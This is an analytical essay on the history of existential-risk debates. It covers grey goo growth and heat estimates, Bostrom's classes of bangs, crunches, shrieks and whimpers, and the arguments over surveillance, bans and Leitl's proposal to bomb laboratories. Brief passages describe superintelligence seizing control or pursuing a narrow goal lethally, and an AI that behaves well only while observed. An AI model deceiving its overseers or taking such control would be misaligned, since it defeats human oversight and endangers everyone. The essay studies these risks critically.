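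More was blunter in his reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and asked how they would stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that promised enormous benefits. Joy had recommended the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion. More answered that six billion people, many in desperate need of what the technologies could provide, would not read the Dalai Lama and comply. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

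More's two complaints are connected, because people would evade any ban mild enough for a free society, and preventing that would require constant surveillance of laboratories and computers. Kurzweil later made a similar point, saying that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state. For people who worry about controlled futures as well as extinction, this is the most serious objection to Joy, because his remedy could produce one of the terrible outcomes he complained that others had left out.

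More was too gloomy about nuclear weapons, however. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. Treaties, export controls and alliances slowed the spread without stopping it, and nobody had to impose a world dictatorship. A ban that only slows the spread of a dangerous technology could give people years to prepare a defence, but it would be nearly useless against a weapon that could end the world the first time anyone used it.

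More's objection that a ban would cost lives also depends on whether the ban works. If it fails, people lose the cures and get no protection. If it prevents extinction, it keeps the patients who needed those cures from dying that way, so More would have to compare their risk of dying from disease with the risk of extinction.

### How fast grey goo could spread

Joy wrote that grey goo could begin with "a simple laboratory accident". Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, responded that spring with *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the first detailed calculation of how the disaster would unfold. "Ecophagy" was his word for eating an environment. He thought an accident very unlikely, because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would need long and deliberate design. Toth-Fejel noted that nobody had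 yet built even an ordinary self-copying machine, half a century after the mathematician John von Neumann described how one might work.

Freitas assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. If energy were unlimited and the machines had no distance to travel, the descendants of a single machine would reach that 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

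Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to cover the globe from one starting point. An attacker could cut this to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites at once.

Heat sets a stricter limit. Following Drexler's figures, Freitas assumed that turning living matter into machines would give off about 100 million joules for each kilogram. For the whole biosphere that makes about 5 × 10²³ joules, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. A surface four degrees warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than before, so getting rid of the heat would take

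5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 20 months. Goo in more of a hurry would heat the planet further. If it let the average temperature reach 27°C, the last seventeen doublings would take about seven months. Freitas therefore wanted satellites to watch the Earth in infrared light for unexplained hot spots.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney, a programmer on the extropian list, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers into a vague debate but disputed his conclusions. Finney argued that the 20-month figure made sense only for goo designed to consume the world undetected. It also assumed goo less efficient than green plants, which give off about 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 million joules per kilogram, an estimate of seven months would fall to about three weeks. He added that detecting the goo wouldn't stop it. Freitas's most ambitious defence would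 use 10²¹ tiny robots to enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney wrote that goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone could build that.

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of the paper, replied the next day that he knew of no way for such machines to be both fast and energy-efficient. Chemical processes that waste little heat have to run slowly, so early goo would be either hot or slow. This is a good answer to the three-week figure, though it assumes that no undiscovered design could avoid the trade-off. More importantly, Bradbury conceded that seven months would be ample if defences were ready, but that even 20 months wouldn't help if nobody took the threat seriously. Freitas had calculated how much warning people might get, but that alone doesn't show that they would be safe.

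Another of Freitas's scenarios gives much less warning. Airborne machines build themselves from carbon dioxide and water vapour, use sunlight for power and multiply until they blot out the Sun. Starting from one machine, they would block 1% of the light after about 1.85 days and all of it after two days, leaving roughly three and a half hours between the first dimming and darkness. Freitas proposed releasing 88 kilograms of net-carrying robots from each of a million sites, but the robots would need about a day to sweep the atmosphere once. He noted that the machines would multiply more slowly once they shaded one another, so the robots could catch up after the sky went dark. If sensitive dust monitors could detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, the same growth rate would give about 14 hours' notice.

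Joy was unimpressed. Late in 2000 he called a shield of this kind "outlandishly dangerous" and couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

### Whether narrower bans would work

Freitas also recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves in the open, while allowing computer simulations of them to continue. Kurzweil similarly endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and a ban on machines that carry their own copying instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to receive those instructions from a secure central computer, so any that escaped could no longer multiply.

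Limits like these avoid most of the drawbacks that Kurzweil and More complained about. A factory that stays on a workbench and runs on supplied chemicals could make the same medicines as one that moves freely outdoors, so companies would lose little by obeying, and far fewer researchers would have a reason to work in secret. In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle compared this approach to the way governments treat explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only specialists may handle plastic explosives, and treaties restrict nuclear warheads.

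Defence research would suffer somewhat, because Drexler had wanted to study real dangerous machines in sealed laboratories, and a moratorium on hardware would leave researchers with simulations. Enforcement is a bigger problem. A legal nanofactory would supply only part of what a weapon-maker needs, since goo must also move, protect itself, carry its own plans and digest whatever it finds, but someone would still have to look for people attempting the rest. Kurzweil's list of protections includes regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for keywords. Narrow limits would interfere with fewer honest scientists than Joy's inspections would, but they might require nearly as much surveillance of everyone else.

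They also suit nanotechnology better than the other two fields. Living cells carry their own instructions, so the broadcast architecture can't make an engineered germ safe, as Kurzweil acknowledged. Biologists have sometimes limited specific kinds of research by other means. In 1974 leading researchers called a temporary halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and work resumed under safety rules. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists urged their colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed copies of natural ones and might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In both cases, researchers were giving up something specific and could get most of its benefits in other ways.

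The useful and dangerous parts of robotics cannot be separated in this way, because good decision-making makes an intelligent machine useful but also leads people to depend on it, as they do in Kaczynski's first scenario. Kurzweil's proposed limits on self-copying machines would not prevent that scenario or the one in which an elite controls the machines.

By late 2003 Joy sounded closer to Drexler than to his own essay. He said that the technologies wouldn't stop themselves, so people should do all they could to give "the good guys" a lead. Freitas and Merkle took this as an admission that he had been wrong, but it needn't be one, because holding everyone else back would also give the good guys a lead.

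## Bostrom's ranking of extinction, stagnation and flawed futures, 2002

Joy had complained that the usual estimates of the danger left out futures that were terrible but not fatal. Two years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave an estimate that included them. He put extinction, lasting tyranny and permanent stagnation into a single category, and wrote that it would be misguided to set the probability of such a disaster below 25%. This figure covers the whole category, not extinction alone, and is not specific to the present century.

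The paper began as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice to the institute's readers, Bostrom said he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. He thanked Leslie, Hanson, Gubrud and Freitas for their comments and Joy for discussions, so he had heard from many of the people whose arguments he was weighing.

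### The definition and the four classes

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A recession in one country and a thinner ozone layer are both endurable, but the first is local and the second is global. He calls a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence is terminal for one person, and genocide or permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

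Bostrom counts a disaster as existential only if the damage is permanent. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, but it wouldn't qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. He judges a risk by the probability people should assign to it given what they know at the time. He therefore counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because people feared it would ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it couldn't have.

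Bostrom divides these disasters into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

| Class | What happens | Main entries | Bostrom's view of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nanotechnological weapons, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence | No figure |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but never becomes posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress, insuperable technical difficulties | "Much smaller" than that of a bang |
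| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A takeover by one uploaded mind, a flawed superintelligence, a lasting tyranny | "Substantial" |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what we value | Competition that rewards other things, conquest by aliens | "Significant" |

Bostrom meant the word "significant" to cover both whimpers, but he thought humanity was very unlikely to encounter aliens any time soon and was content to leave that problem to future generations.

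### Where enslavement and stagnation fall

Bostrom has no separate class for enslavement. One of his crunches is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, prevents revolts with surveillance or mind control, and permanently stops technological progress. One of his shrieks is a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and permanently imposes the group's values on a posthuman world. Ordinary people under the two regimes might be equally unfree, and only the technology around them would differ. Kaczynski's domesticated masses would be living in a crunch if their elite remained human, and in a shriek if the elite became posthuman.

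A single person could also bring about a shriek. If uploading comes before human-level AI, one upload might improve itself until it far surpasses everyone else, then stop other people from uploading. The future would then reflect one egoist's preferences. In a footnote, Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely would also cause a shriek, unless it was so limited that it didn't count as a form of posthumanity itself.

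A superintelligence that kills everyone is harder to classify than Bostrom's list suggests. He places it among the bangs, where intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, but the machine would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. He also lists flawed superintelligence under shrieks. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom says that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if other intelligent beings carry on what people valued. By that test, a machine that kills everyone and preserves nothing worthwhile is a disaster whichever class it belongs to. Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction simply by adding up the probabilities of the bangs.

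Bostrom classed most stalled futures as "crunches". After a collapse, survivors might find that the most accessible coal, oil and ores had already been used up. Becoming posthuman might also be too difficult for anyone ever to manage. Bostrom considered whether humanity might become less intelligent because clever people have fewer children, but he thought such evolution much too slow to matter and noted that IQ scores had been rising.

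Bostrom doesn't count a temporary dark age as a crunch, but he mentions a view on which even a delay could be a disaster. If a good future has to include most of the people alive now, a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would come too late for nearly all of them. At the death rate he gives, 150,000 people a day, about 4.4 billion would die in the meantime. He leaves open whether to value the future this way, but the choice greatly affects how bad stagnation looks, because on this view a pause of one lifetime is as final as a permanent halt.

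### The order of the bangs

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. A disaster in a physics experiment
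9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom ranked nanotechnological weapons first because he expected them to be much easier to build than a defence against them. Until a defence existed, anyone who obtained the technology could destroy the biosphere. Even if defenders could stop a terrorist, he feared the arms race between states that Gubrud had described. Grey goo ranked only sixth, since engineers have several ways to prevent such an accident. But military pressure might keep them from using these safeguards, just as the nuclear powers keep missiles on hair-trigger alert when they could have limited the technology to reactors, which could never destroy the planet.

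Bostrom was less sure that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He wrote that it counts as an existential risk as long as we can't be sure it wouldn't, and that future arsenals might be larger, because the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained. By 2009 he was describing a full-scale war between Russia and the United States as unlikely to cause extinction. Ranking nuclear war second could still be right. If a war has a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of leaving no survivors if it does, it adds a 0.5% risk of extinction, the same as a disaster that has a 0.5% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone.

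Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The harm comes from a goal that leaves out everything else its makers care about, not from hostility. For engineered disease, Bostrom could point to a recent case in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They had published the work openly.

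Bostrom offered the order as "a basis for further discussion", and parts of it look arbitrary. He ranked "something unforeseen" below five specific technological dangers, yet in 2009 he observed that people had thought of many of the greatest risks only in recent decades, which suggests that they have missed others. He also excluded supervolcanoes as too unlikely and put runaway warming last. The astronomer Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, includes both among the realistic existential risks, although he has worked with Bostrom and shares his general outlook.

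### What the 25% covers

The 25% covers bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers together, and Bostrom never divided it among them. It could be 17% for bangs, 1% for crunches, 5% for shrieks and 2% for whimpers, or 9%, 1%, 12% and 3%. Both divisions fit what he wrote, since he said that crunches were much less likely than bangs but never compared bangs with shrieks. The largest risk is extinction in the first division and survival in a badly flawed world in the second. The 25% is also a minimum, because he added that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

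The 25% figure has no deadline, as Bostrom confirmed in 2009 when he restated it with the words "no time limit". The 20% minimum in his FAQ covered only the period before humanity gets the opportunity to become posthuman. A total for all time can stay as low as 25% only if the danger eventually almost disappears. For example, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to 25% in about 96 years. If the annual risk then fell to 0.03%, the total would still reach about 44% after another thousand years.

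Bostrom had some reasons to expect the danger to fall. A superintelligence that turned out well could foresee threats and guard against them, and colonies around other stars would make it harder for one disaster to reach everyone. By then people would also have invented most of the dangerous technologies and survived them. These reasons apply best to extinction. They don't apply to a lasting tyranny, which a superintelligent guardian or a single authority over all the colonies could make more secure.

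### How far his methods support the figure

Bostrom's "direct method" estimates the chance of avoiding disaster by giving each possible disaster a probability and subtracting their sum from one. Adding the probabilities of independent dangers slightly overstates the total risk, but the main difficulty is that Bostrom gave no probabilities. He listed questions a forecaster would need to answer, including how much harder it is to build a defence than a weapon and whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he didn't answer them.

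The indirect method relies on general facts about the world instead of guesses about particular inventions. It draws on the Great Filter, the Doomsday argument, the simulation argument and possible biases in how people judge risk. By Bostrom's own account, the first two add little, because he thought the Great Filter could well be behind us and that applying the Doomsday argument to our actual situation was a mistake.

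The simulation argument starts from the computing power that a posthuman civilisation might have. It could run detailed simulations of its ancestors, containing people who can't tell that they live in a computer. Suppose that 1% of civilisations at our stage become posthuman, that 1% of those run such simulations, and that each of these runs a million. The average number of simulated histories for every real one is then

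0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100.

If the histories have about the same number of people, 100 of every 101 people with experiences like ours, or 99%, live in simulations. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to believe that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many simulations, or, as some philosophers hold, that a computer can't reproduce a conscious mind.

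For example, someone might give a 30% chance to humanity never becoming posthuman, 30% to a posthuman future with no simulations, and 40% to a posthuman future with a great many. If she is certain that she isn't in a simulation, she has to rule out the third possibility, which raises her estimate for the first to 50%. If she is willing to believe that she is in one, she can keep her original 30%, but she has to worry that someone will switch the simulation off. Either way, the result depends mostly on the percentages she started with.

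The argument also can't distinguish extinction from stagnation, because neither leads to posthumans who run simulations. A posthuman future without simulations need not be bad, since people might consider it cruel to simulate their ancestors' wars and diseases, or might prefer to do other things. Bostrom did conclude that a future of rich, free individuals with human-like motives had become less likely, presumably because some of them would want to run simulations. A world ruled by one authority that forbids simulations would fit the argument better, so the argument shifts some probability towards controlled futures.

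Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to find a future plausible because it resembles films and novels. Audiences enjoy watching heroes repel robot warriors, but hardly anyone makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out and nothing follows. He therefore recommended giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to exciting ones. In a footnote, he called the chance of extermination in a conventional war with roughly human-level robots "extremely small".

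Correcting for a taste for drama is good advice, but it doesn't clearly support Bostrom's own weighting. A lone madman with a world-destroying weapon is a thriller plot, and Joy had found something close to it in a Frank Herbert novel. The dullest future is one in which research gradually gets harder, nobody becomes posthuman and nothing much happens. The correction should make such a crunch seem more likely relative to a bang. It should also make it seem more likely that self-copying machines will never work well enough to threaten anybody.

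Bostrom was cautious about the other psychological evidence. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, and 94% of sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. But studies disagree about how people judge risks, and he warned that even a firm finding about personal risks might not apply to human extinction.

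The direct case for 25% is that several expected technologies could each destroy or permanently cripple civilisation, and humanity has no experience of surviving them. This is a good reason to reject a figure close to zero, but not to prefer 25% to 10%. Bostrom called his estimate a subjective opinion and added that a risk of about 1% would still deserve very serious attention, so his case for studying the subject doesn't depend on the 25% figure.

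### Whether it would be a disaster to stay human

If people lived in peace and comfort for the next million years, with lifespans and minds much like ours, Bostrom would classify the outcome as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster. He accepted this consequence, writing that without technology the chances of avoiding existential disaster would be "nil", because failing to develop it would itself be one.

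Verdoux objected in a footnote to *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009) that the definition is "highly theory-dependent", because it implicitly refers to a posthuman state that Bostrom assumes to be desirable. The criticism fits the class of crunches better than the definition. Someone could agree that permanently curtailing humanity's potential would be terrible, but think that this potential consists of justice, art or holiness, none of which requires posthumans.

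Because Bostrom thought crunches so unlikely, removing them would hardly change his 25%. The total changes far more for someone who rejects the posthuman futures that he counts as successes. Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist, wanted to keep technology from altering human nature. In the division with 17% for bangs and 1% for crunches, 75% is left for futures that Bostrom would welcome. A strict follower of Fukuyama might accept all of these probabilities but regard every posthuman future as a loss, and would then put the chance of disaster at 99%. The remaining 1% covers futures in which people stay as they are, and some of those futures would be miserable.

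Verdoux was an unusual critic because he supported transhumanism without believing in progress. He counted one or two kinds of existential risk before 1945, from comets and asteroids, and 23 in Bostrom's paper. From this he concluded that a century of technology would multiply the kinds of risk by between 12 and 23. The comparison is unconvincing because the ratio mostly reflects how finely Bostrom divided his list. Four of the 23 entries are "something unforeseen", and nanotechnology and superintelligence each appear twice. The list also includes natural disease and hostile aliens, which are not products of technology.

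Verdoux also saw a rising trend in published estimates, but the ones he cited don't rise. They were President Kennedy's estimate of a 33% to 50% chance of nuclear war in 1962, Leslie's 30%, Bostrom's 25% and the 50% that the astronomer Martin Rees gave for the twenty-first century. Kennedy's estimate also concerned war rather than extinction. Verdoux wrote that Bostrom's figure applied to the next hundred years, but Bostrom set no time limit.

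His better arguments concern what technology has done for people's lives. He pointed out that a worldwide shield against grey goo would only restore roughly the safety everyone had before anyone could make the goo. He also cited the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who found that health declined after people took up farming and mostly didn't recover until the twentieth century, and then mainly in rich countries. Kurzweil had compared modern life with that of a few centuries ago, when Europeans in towns may have been among the sickliest people in history. It is much harder to argue for progress by comparing modern life with that of hunter-gatherers.

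If people once lived well with simple tools, a future without further progress need not be miserable, and anyone who calls it a disaster has to explain why. But Verdoux himself rejected a return to such a life because hunting and gathering could feed only a small part of the present population.

He supported transhumanism because he thought every alternative was more dangerous. Bans would drive research underground, he argued, while people with enhanced minds might be better able to control their inventions. He called this route the "safest unsafe passage". On this view, humanity should become posthuman to survive, and even people who see nothing desirable in posthuman life have a reason to fear stagnation.

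That reason is strongest when progress stops at a dangerous point, where people have powerful weapons but no better judgement or defences. It is much weaker for a world with simple technology. Our species has survived natural hazards for tens of thousands of years, and an asteroid or comet a kilometre or more across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years. A low-technology world could therefore last a very long time, although moving to one from the present world would probably kill billions.

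An objection also came from the opposite direction in 2015, when the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded, published an essay that called this idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat.

### From crunches to permanent stagnation, 2009 and 2013

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom replaced the four classes with four broad courses history might take: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, and posthumanity. He recommended the neutral term "technological development" over "progress", since greater technical power doesn't necessarily make life better. He also no longer tied posthumanity to altered bodies, so a society could qualify because its population or its members' lifespans had grown enormously.

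Bostrom thought a permanent plateau unlikely. If the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, it would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. He argued that natural laws don't appear to rule out a posthuman society, and that if reaching one takes many manageable steps, their number would only delay it. Some systems may be too complex for anyone to build, but to cause a permanent plateau, this barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.

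People might also decide to stop technological development. Their decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom doubted that anyone could achieve this without surveillance or mind control so powerful that the result would itself count as posthuman.

Repeated collapse seemed even less stable to him, because each cycle offers another chance of extinction or of escape. If civilisation had a 3% chance of dying out and a 2% chance of reaching posthumanity in every cycle, the chance that the pattern would still be going after a hundred cycles is about 0.6%. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that stagnation only postpones one of two outcomes. The one exception Bostrom allowed was a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance, which might hold civilisation at the same level far longer than chance would. Stagnation is therefore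 most likely to last when someone enforces it, which makes it a controlled future as well.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised his classes again, to human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. These correspond roughly to bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that are feasible. The class includes civilisations that collapse and never recover, level off, or keep collapsing and recovering, so it combines several of the courses he had described in 2009. A lasting tyranny counts as stagnation if it prevents technological maturity, and as flawed realisation if it arises or continues once maturity has been reached.

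The new wording partly answers Verdoux, because technological maturity describes what a civilisation can do and doesn't require its members to become a different kind of being. But a contented society that deliberately stopped short of it would still count as a disaster. Bostrom argued in defence that we don't yet know what is ultimately valuable and should keep our options open until we know more. This is a better argument than assuming that posthumans would live better lives. However, it also applies to irreversible changes, because a transition that left no unaltered humans would close off an option just as a permanent ban would.

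### Becker and Ćirković

The science journalist Adam Becker attacked this way of thinking in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Most of humanity's greatest problems, he wrote, are social problems that need social solutions, and "technology can't heal the world". He also doubted that space colonies would be a refuge. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were coming, he would rather stay on Earth than move to the kind of Mars base that Elon Musk wants to build, because although everyone on Earth would probably die, everyone on Mars certainly would once supplies stopped arriving.

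In a hostile review, Ćirković replied that a colony would need supplies only at first and would almost certainly become independent later. He is right that nobody should judge every future settlement by one present plan. But he doesn't say when a colony would become independent, and until it did, it wouldn't protect humanity from the loss of the Earth.

He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligence as a fantasy while calling for regulation to stop companies from building it. The two positions conflict only if preventing superintelligence is Becker's sole reason for regulation. A government can sensibly restrain people who pursue an impossible goal if they waste resources or hurt others. Ćirković himself attributes the demand for regulation to Becker's politics, which weakens the charge. The same reply works for space travel, since a project can fail completely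 and still cost a great deal of money.

His main claim is that no future is possible without successful management of existential risks. This is close to a truism for extinction, but Bostrom's term also covers crunches and shrieks, such as a stalled world or a permanent tyranny, in which people still have a future, however bad. Becker could therefore want to prevent human extinction as much as anyone does and still deny that failing to become posthuman, or to settle the galaxy, would be a disaster. Becker admits that he doesn't know what should replace the vision of an immortal future in space, but he can reject it without having an alternative.

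Ćirković has a more relevant argument against the critic Adam Kirsch, who hopes that people can reject both posthumanity and the environmentalist wish for a world without humans. Ćirković thinks this middle course would be unstable, because evolution would continue even if people voted against it, and a liberal society that left its members unaltered would sooner or later face a fanatic with a weapon of mass destruction. He adds that posthumans needn't replace ordinary people, since bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved. Moravec's example of the South American marsupials is less comforting. Even if Ćirković is right that a merely human future can't last, someone who would have preferred that future could accept his prediction and still regret the outcome.

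## How much control and delay to accept to prevent extinction

Halting dangerous research to prevent extinction works only if everyone halts, which may require surveillance or force. The authority that enforces the halt could become a lasting tyranny, and a halt meant to be temporary could become permanent. In 2000, More and Kurzweil warned Joy that his bans would require a police state. Bostrom nevertheless accepted surveillance and even war as ways to prevent extinction in his 2002 paper. The following year he tried to estimate how much would be lost by delay. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that fear of extinction could itself lead to tyranny.

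### Pre-emptive force and surveillance

Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a fairly general assembler. Experts can already tell that destructive self-copying machines will be much easier to build than a defence against them, and designs for such machines may be on the internet. Because scientists have published nearly all the research, other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Eventually a hostile state, a hate group or a lone psychopath would destroy the biosphere.

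Bostrom thought the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence was ready. Countries would agree to limit their use temporarily and accept thorough monitoring. If a state refused to join, the others would first try persuasion and then threaten or use force. Bostrom considered going ahead without safeguards an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted any attack to be no larger than necessary, and suggested compensating the people of the country attacked, since many of them would bear little or no blame. He also wanted democracies to discuss the problem in advance, because voters rarely support a war before they have seen the danger, and in this case the first demonstration "might itself be the end".

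Force looks unavoidable here because Bostrom assumes facts that a real government would have to find out. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that inspectors then failed to find. A government assessing a kind of weapon that nobody had ever built would have even less evidence. The controls might also never end, because they last until there is a working defence, and it may be impossible to build one.

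Bostrom hoped to avoid such emergencies through what he called differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before engineered germs became easy to make. He called advances neutral if they helped attackers and defenders equally, but welcomed even these from countries "we identify as responsible", because they would increase those countries' lead over their enemies.

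Like Yudkowsky a year earlier, he wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying weapons and an adequate defence. He wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. But waiting might make those dangers smaller. Suppose ten more years of research would cut the risk from superintelligence from 40% to 20%, and that a successful superintelligence would end all other risks. If humanity goes ahead now, its chance of survival is 60%. If it waits, its chance is 80% of its chance of surviving the ten years, so waiting is better unless other dangers have more than a 25% chance of destroying humanity in that time.

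Bostrom also recommended developing surveillance "as vigorously as possible", because it would make regulations easier to enforce. But his list of existential disasters includes a world regime that uses surveillance to prevent revolts and stop progress. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to choose whatever gives the highest probability of avoiding existential disaster, and it can be used to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of such a regime. Suppose worldwide monitoring would cut the risk of extinction from 15% to 10% but raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 5% to 12%. The total risk would rise from 20% to 22%, so someone following Maxipok would reject the monitoring. Someone who considers tyranny only half as bad as extinction would get a weighted total of 17.5 without monitoring and 16 with it, and would accept it. Maxipok rests on the large assumption that all existential disasters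 are equally bad.

Bostrom later argued that the case for surveillance depends on how dangerous technology turns out to be. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as saying that the reason for "comprehensive surveillance and global governance" is roughly as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable. By "vulnerable" he meant that some future invention would probably devastate civilisation unless governments had much stronger powers to prevent it.

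### Leitl's proposal to bomb laboratories

Members of the extropian list argued about pre-emptive force in the autumn of 2000. Eugene Leitl said that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat to the world. He called himself a Peacer, after the rulers in Vinge's novel *The Peace War* who keep advanced technology from everyone else. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people running the facilities.

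Leitl replied that if he was wrong, some researchers would die, but if they were wrong, a runaway AI could kill everyone on planets across millions of light years, and he liked those odds. Suppose a strike kills 100 people, and the laboratory might otherwise kill all six billion people then alive. Going by expected deaths alone, the strike is justified if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 60 million, a chance nobody could distinguish from zero. If the strike also has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, the threshold rises to about 1 in 6,000. Whether the strike is justified therefore depends heavily on side effects that Leitl left out.

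On 1 October Yudkowsky objected that a mistaken strike could doom the Earth too, by destroying the AI that would have saved it from grey goo. He added that if one small planet could wipe out its neighbours for millions of light years, aliens would already have done it to us. His main objection was that Leitl would be committing murder. Leitl's rule, he argued, would let anyone kill people who worked on a technology they distrusted, and would give Yudkowsky the right to kill Leitl at once for slowing down AI.

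This last objection applies to governments as well as to list members. Suppose any of twenty governments may bomb a laboratory it judges dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless one. The chance that at least one government will bomb a harmless laboratory is then about 64%. Bostrom's coalition would reduce this risk because its members would have to agree, but he also allowed a single powerful nation to act alone.

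Leitl answered that he would bomb credible developers of grey goo as well. He wanted second, third and fourth opinions before any attack, but he accepted that errors would happen and pointed out that deciding to do nothing could also be an error. He also suggested a peaceful precaution, settling as many people as possible in self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth. That would protect humanity from goo and germs, though not from a hostile superintelligence.

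Yudkowsky's alternative was to trust the engineers. He wrote that voting and laws make sense when people have to go on living together, but that building the first superintelligence is a single decision about an engineering problem, and that scientists are mostly benevolent. Hanson pointed out that a week earlier Yudkowsky had refused to trust the "EarthWeb" because people get emotional. The EarthWeb was a proposed system of markets and software through which the whole public could influence decisions. Hanson called Yudkowsky's position "the Spock theory of who to trust". Leitl and Yudkowsky disagreed about force, but both would have left the decision about superintelligence to a few people whom nobody had chosen.

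The thread's other contributors mostly questioned Leitl's certainty. One list member noted that Leitl was assuming the AI would work, would keep improving itself, would want to kill everyone and would succeed. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the danger is about 6%, still far above either threshold for a strike. Samantha Atkins thought Leitl's attitude was "more poisonous" than what he feared. Hanson accepted the need for caution but wrote that if one thing must die for another to be born, it isn't obvious which to prefer.

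On 2 October Yudkowsky quoted Leitl as saying that the logic had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". Leitl had also said that he was interested in molecular circuitry, and Yudkowsky asked whether he hadn't just said that those laboratories should be bombed. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to watch how an AI behaved before letting it become superintelligent. This would help only if an AI that behaved well under observation continued to do so afterwards.

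### Competition and the case for a singleton

A temporary coalition can supply force, but it might take permanent world coordination to prevent what Bostrom had called a whimper, the gradual loss of everything people value. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explained how this loss could happen without a war, an accident or a tyrant.

In one scenario, people upload their minds and copy themselves. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules for arithmetic, language or planning, and to connect modules from different minds. Renting the best arithmetic module is cheaper for an upload than doing its own accounts, so uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose business to the rest. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only a rich and very complex economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition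 leaves them no time for friendship, music or play. They do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

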